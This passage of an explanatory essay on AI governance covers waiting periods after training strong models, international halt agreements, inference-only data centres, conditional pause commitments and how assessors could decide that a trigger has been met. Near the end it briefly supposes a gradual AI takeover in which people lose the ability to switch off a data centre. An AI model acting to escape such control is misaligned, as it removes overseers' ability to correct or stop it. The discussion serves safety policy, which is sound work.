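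His most specific idea is a waiting period. For 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model, a company could use it for some safety work but not to develop the next model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. If each model needed its predecessor's help and took three months to build, a 90-day wait would double the cycle. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would quadruple it. A waiting period therefore slows development most when AI is improving fastest, and it should be much less of a concern to people who doubt that self-improvement is coming.

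OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, replied within hours, calling for a flexible ceiling on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. To move up a level, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, starting with people's ability to see and understand what a model is doing. UA.News points out that they did not say what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* says that democratic governments, rather than any single laboratory, should decide the pace of AI.

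Critics of these plans worry about the regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that Amodei has thought hard about how to control AI but has given no thought to controlling the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules in their own favour. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which quotes him, notes that Google released four new models between mid-October and November 18. A waiting period that only one company observes would do little to slow its rivals.

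### Agreements between countries

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain about a year by slowing down on its own, while an international agreement could gain years or decades. Checking that other countries comply is difficult. If governments made an agreement without preparing for it, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips to reassure the others, which would come close to a full halt.

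One way to avoid this is to make data centres inference-only, meaning that their chips can run existing models but cannot train new ones. This might work because training a very large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a much smaller group can answer a user's question. Inspectors could therefore restrict or monitor the connections between groups of chips. People would keep the AI services they already had, so C would be much smaller.

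Inference-only chips, which can run models but not train them, would not stop all progress. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could use them to produce training data for later, and that researchers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. A country might also hide chips from inspectors. State hazard would remain because existing models would keep running.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants AI development stopped, published a draft halt agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the scale of training, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People would continue to use current systems.

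Bostrom warns that a pause could end in a dangerous jump. This is a particular risk after a long agreement, because countries could then use all the chips they had built in the meantime. In Gan's model, a faster takeoff after a pause can be safer because the world spends less time with each dangerous AI model. But Gan assumes that taking a step faster doesn't make it more dangerous, although hurried developers would probably make more mistakes.

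More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the letter did not ask for a slowdown yet. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance. Such preparation requires little sacrifice and would make a later halt more likely to work, so it is worthwhile even for people who think the danger is small.

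### Promising to stop before there is a reason to

Some companies have promised to act if their models reach certain abilities. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, describes these promises as conditional red lines, which state in advance when a company needs stronger security or safety measures. Under an older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, developers would pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities and resume only once it meets safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions, ranging from a voluntary pause under public pressure to a legal duty. In one, a single auditor tests several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails.

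Deciding in advance saves time because political institutions move slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Officials who had already agreed on a trigger would only have to establish that it had been met.

A promise to halt can also make companies more careful if they believe it. Suppose a halt after an alarm would cost a company 20, and a safety programme costing 2 would cut the chance of an alarm from 30 to 10 percent. If the company is sure that officials would order the halt, the programme saves it 4 on average, so the company adopts it. If the company thinks the chance of a halt after an alarm is only 40 percent, the programme saves 1.6 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company doesn't adopt it.

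Such promises are hardest to keep when they are stricter than the break-even rule. With L at 20C, the break-even probability is 5.6 percent, so officials who had promised to halt at 6 percent would still have a reason to halt when the probability reached that level. If they had promised to halt at 2 percent to make companies more careful, their expected loss at that level would be 1.04C from halting and 0.4C from continuing, so they would be tempted to break the promise.

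Even a promise that passes this test may fail, because the officials or executives who must keep it have other interests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. A government that triggered a halt would probably cause savers large losses within days.

Companies also fear their competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may remove little risk. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that leading American laboratories are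 rarely more than a few months apart, so a pledge with that condition would seldom apply. If every company adopted it and none had a significant lead, all of them could continue development.

Anthropic delayed its next model in November without being bound to, so a company may still slow down after breaking or weakening a pledge, but outsiders cannot count on it. Amodei now says that only a law would make every company comply. Legislators can repeal a law too, but they have to vote in public, while a company can rewrite its policy in a meeting.

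A rule that triggers a 14-day pause is more credible than one that triggers a full halt, because officials are more likely to carry it out. If they do so several times, companies will learn to expect it. The AI Futures Project recommends trying mild versions of such measures now for a similar reason. It warns that a government that plans to wait for a particular milestone may change its mind or notice too late that AI has passed it.

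### Who decides that the trigger has gone off?

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that they never saw the original training date and will not see the day training starts. Anthropic alone will decide when its safeguards are good enough, and it also decides which work counts as safety research and is therefore exempt from its 14-day rule. The post still concludes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company's share prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

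Simple measurements are easier to check. Auditors can count the chips a company uses for customers, and requiring the same minimum share from every company makes it hard for a government to punish one it dislikes. But computing power is a poor indicator of whether a particular model is dangerous. OpenAI proposes measuring perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently, according to UA.News. Reinforcement learning could also make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

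Outside assessors could judge the danger itself, but their judgement would be open to dispute. The AI Futures Project expects companies to put pressure on them, and notes that METR's existing reviews do not give numerical risk estimates. It proposes giving each assessor access similar to an employee's and combining their estimates in an average, with the same weights for every company. As with the four disagreeing experts, one very worried assessor could raise the average enough to trigger a slowdown when the median estimate would not.

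Assessors would also have to agree on what they were predicting, because an AI takeover might happen in many small steps. A company's chief executive might lose the ability to turn off a data centre long before anyone died. A definition that required a billion deaths would be met too late for a government to act. The AI Futures Project prefers a definition based on early signs, although it expects more argument about them.

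A law could use both kinds of measure. If a company exceeded a limit on something auditors can count, a short pause would start automatically, and assessors would then decide whether it was safe to lift it. Companies would have less to gain from disputing the trigger and more reason to give the assessors the evidence they needed. Officials would still have to decide what to do if the assessors disagreed when the pause was due to end.
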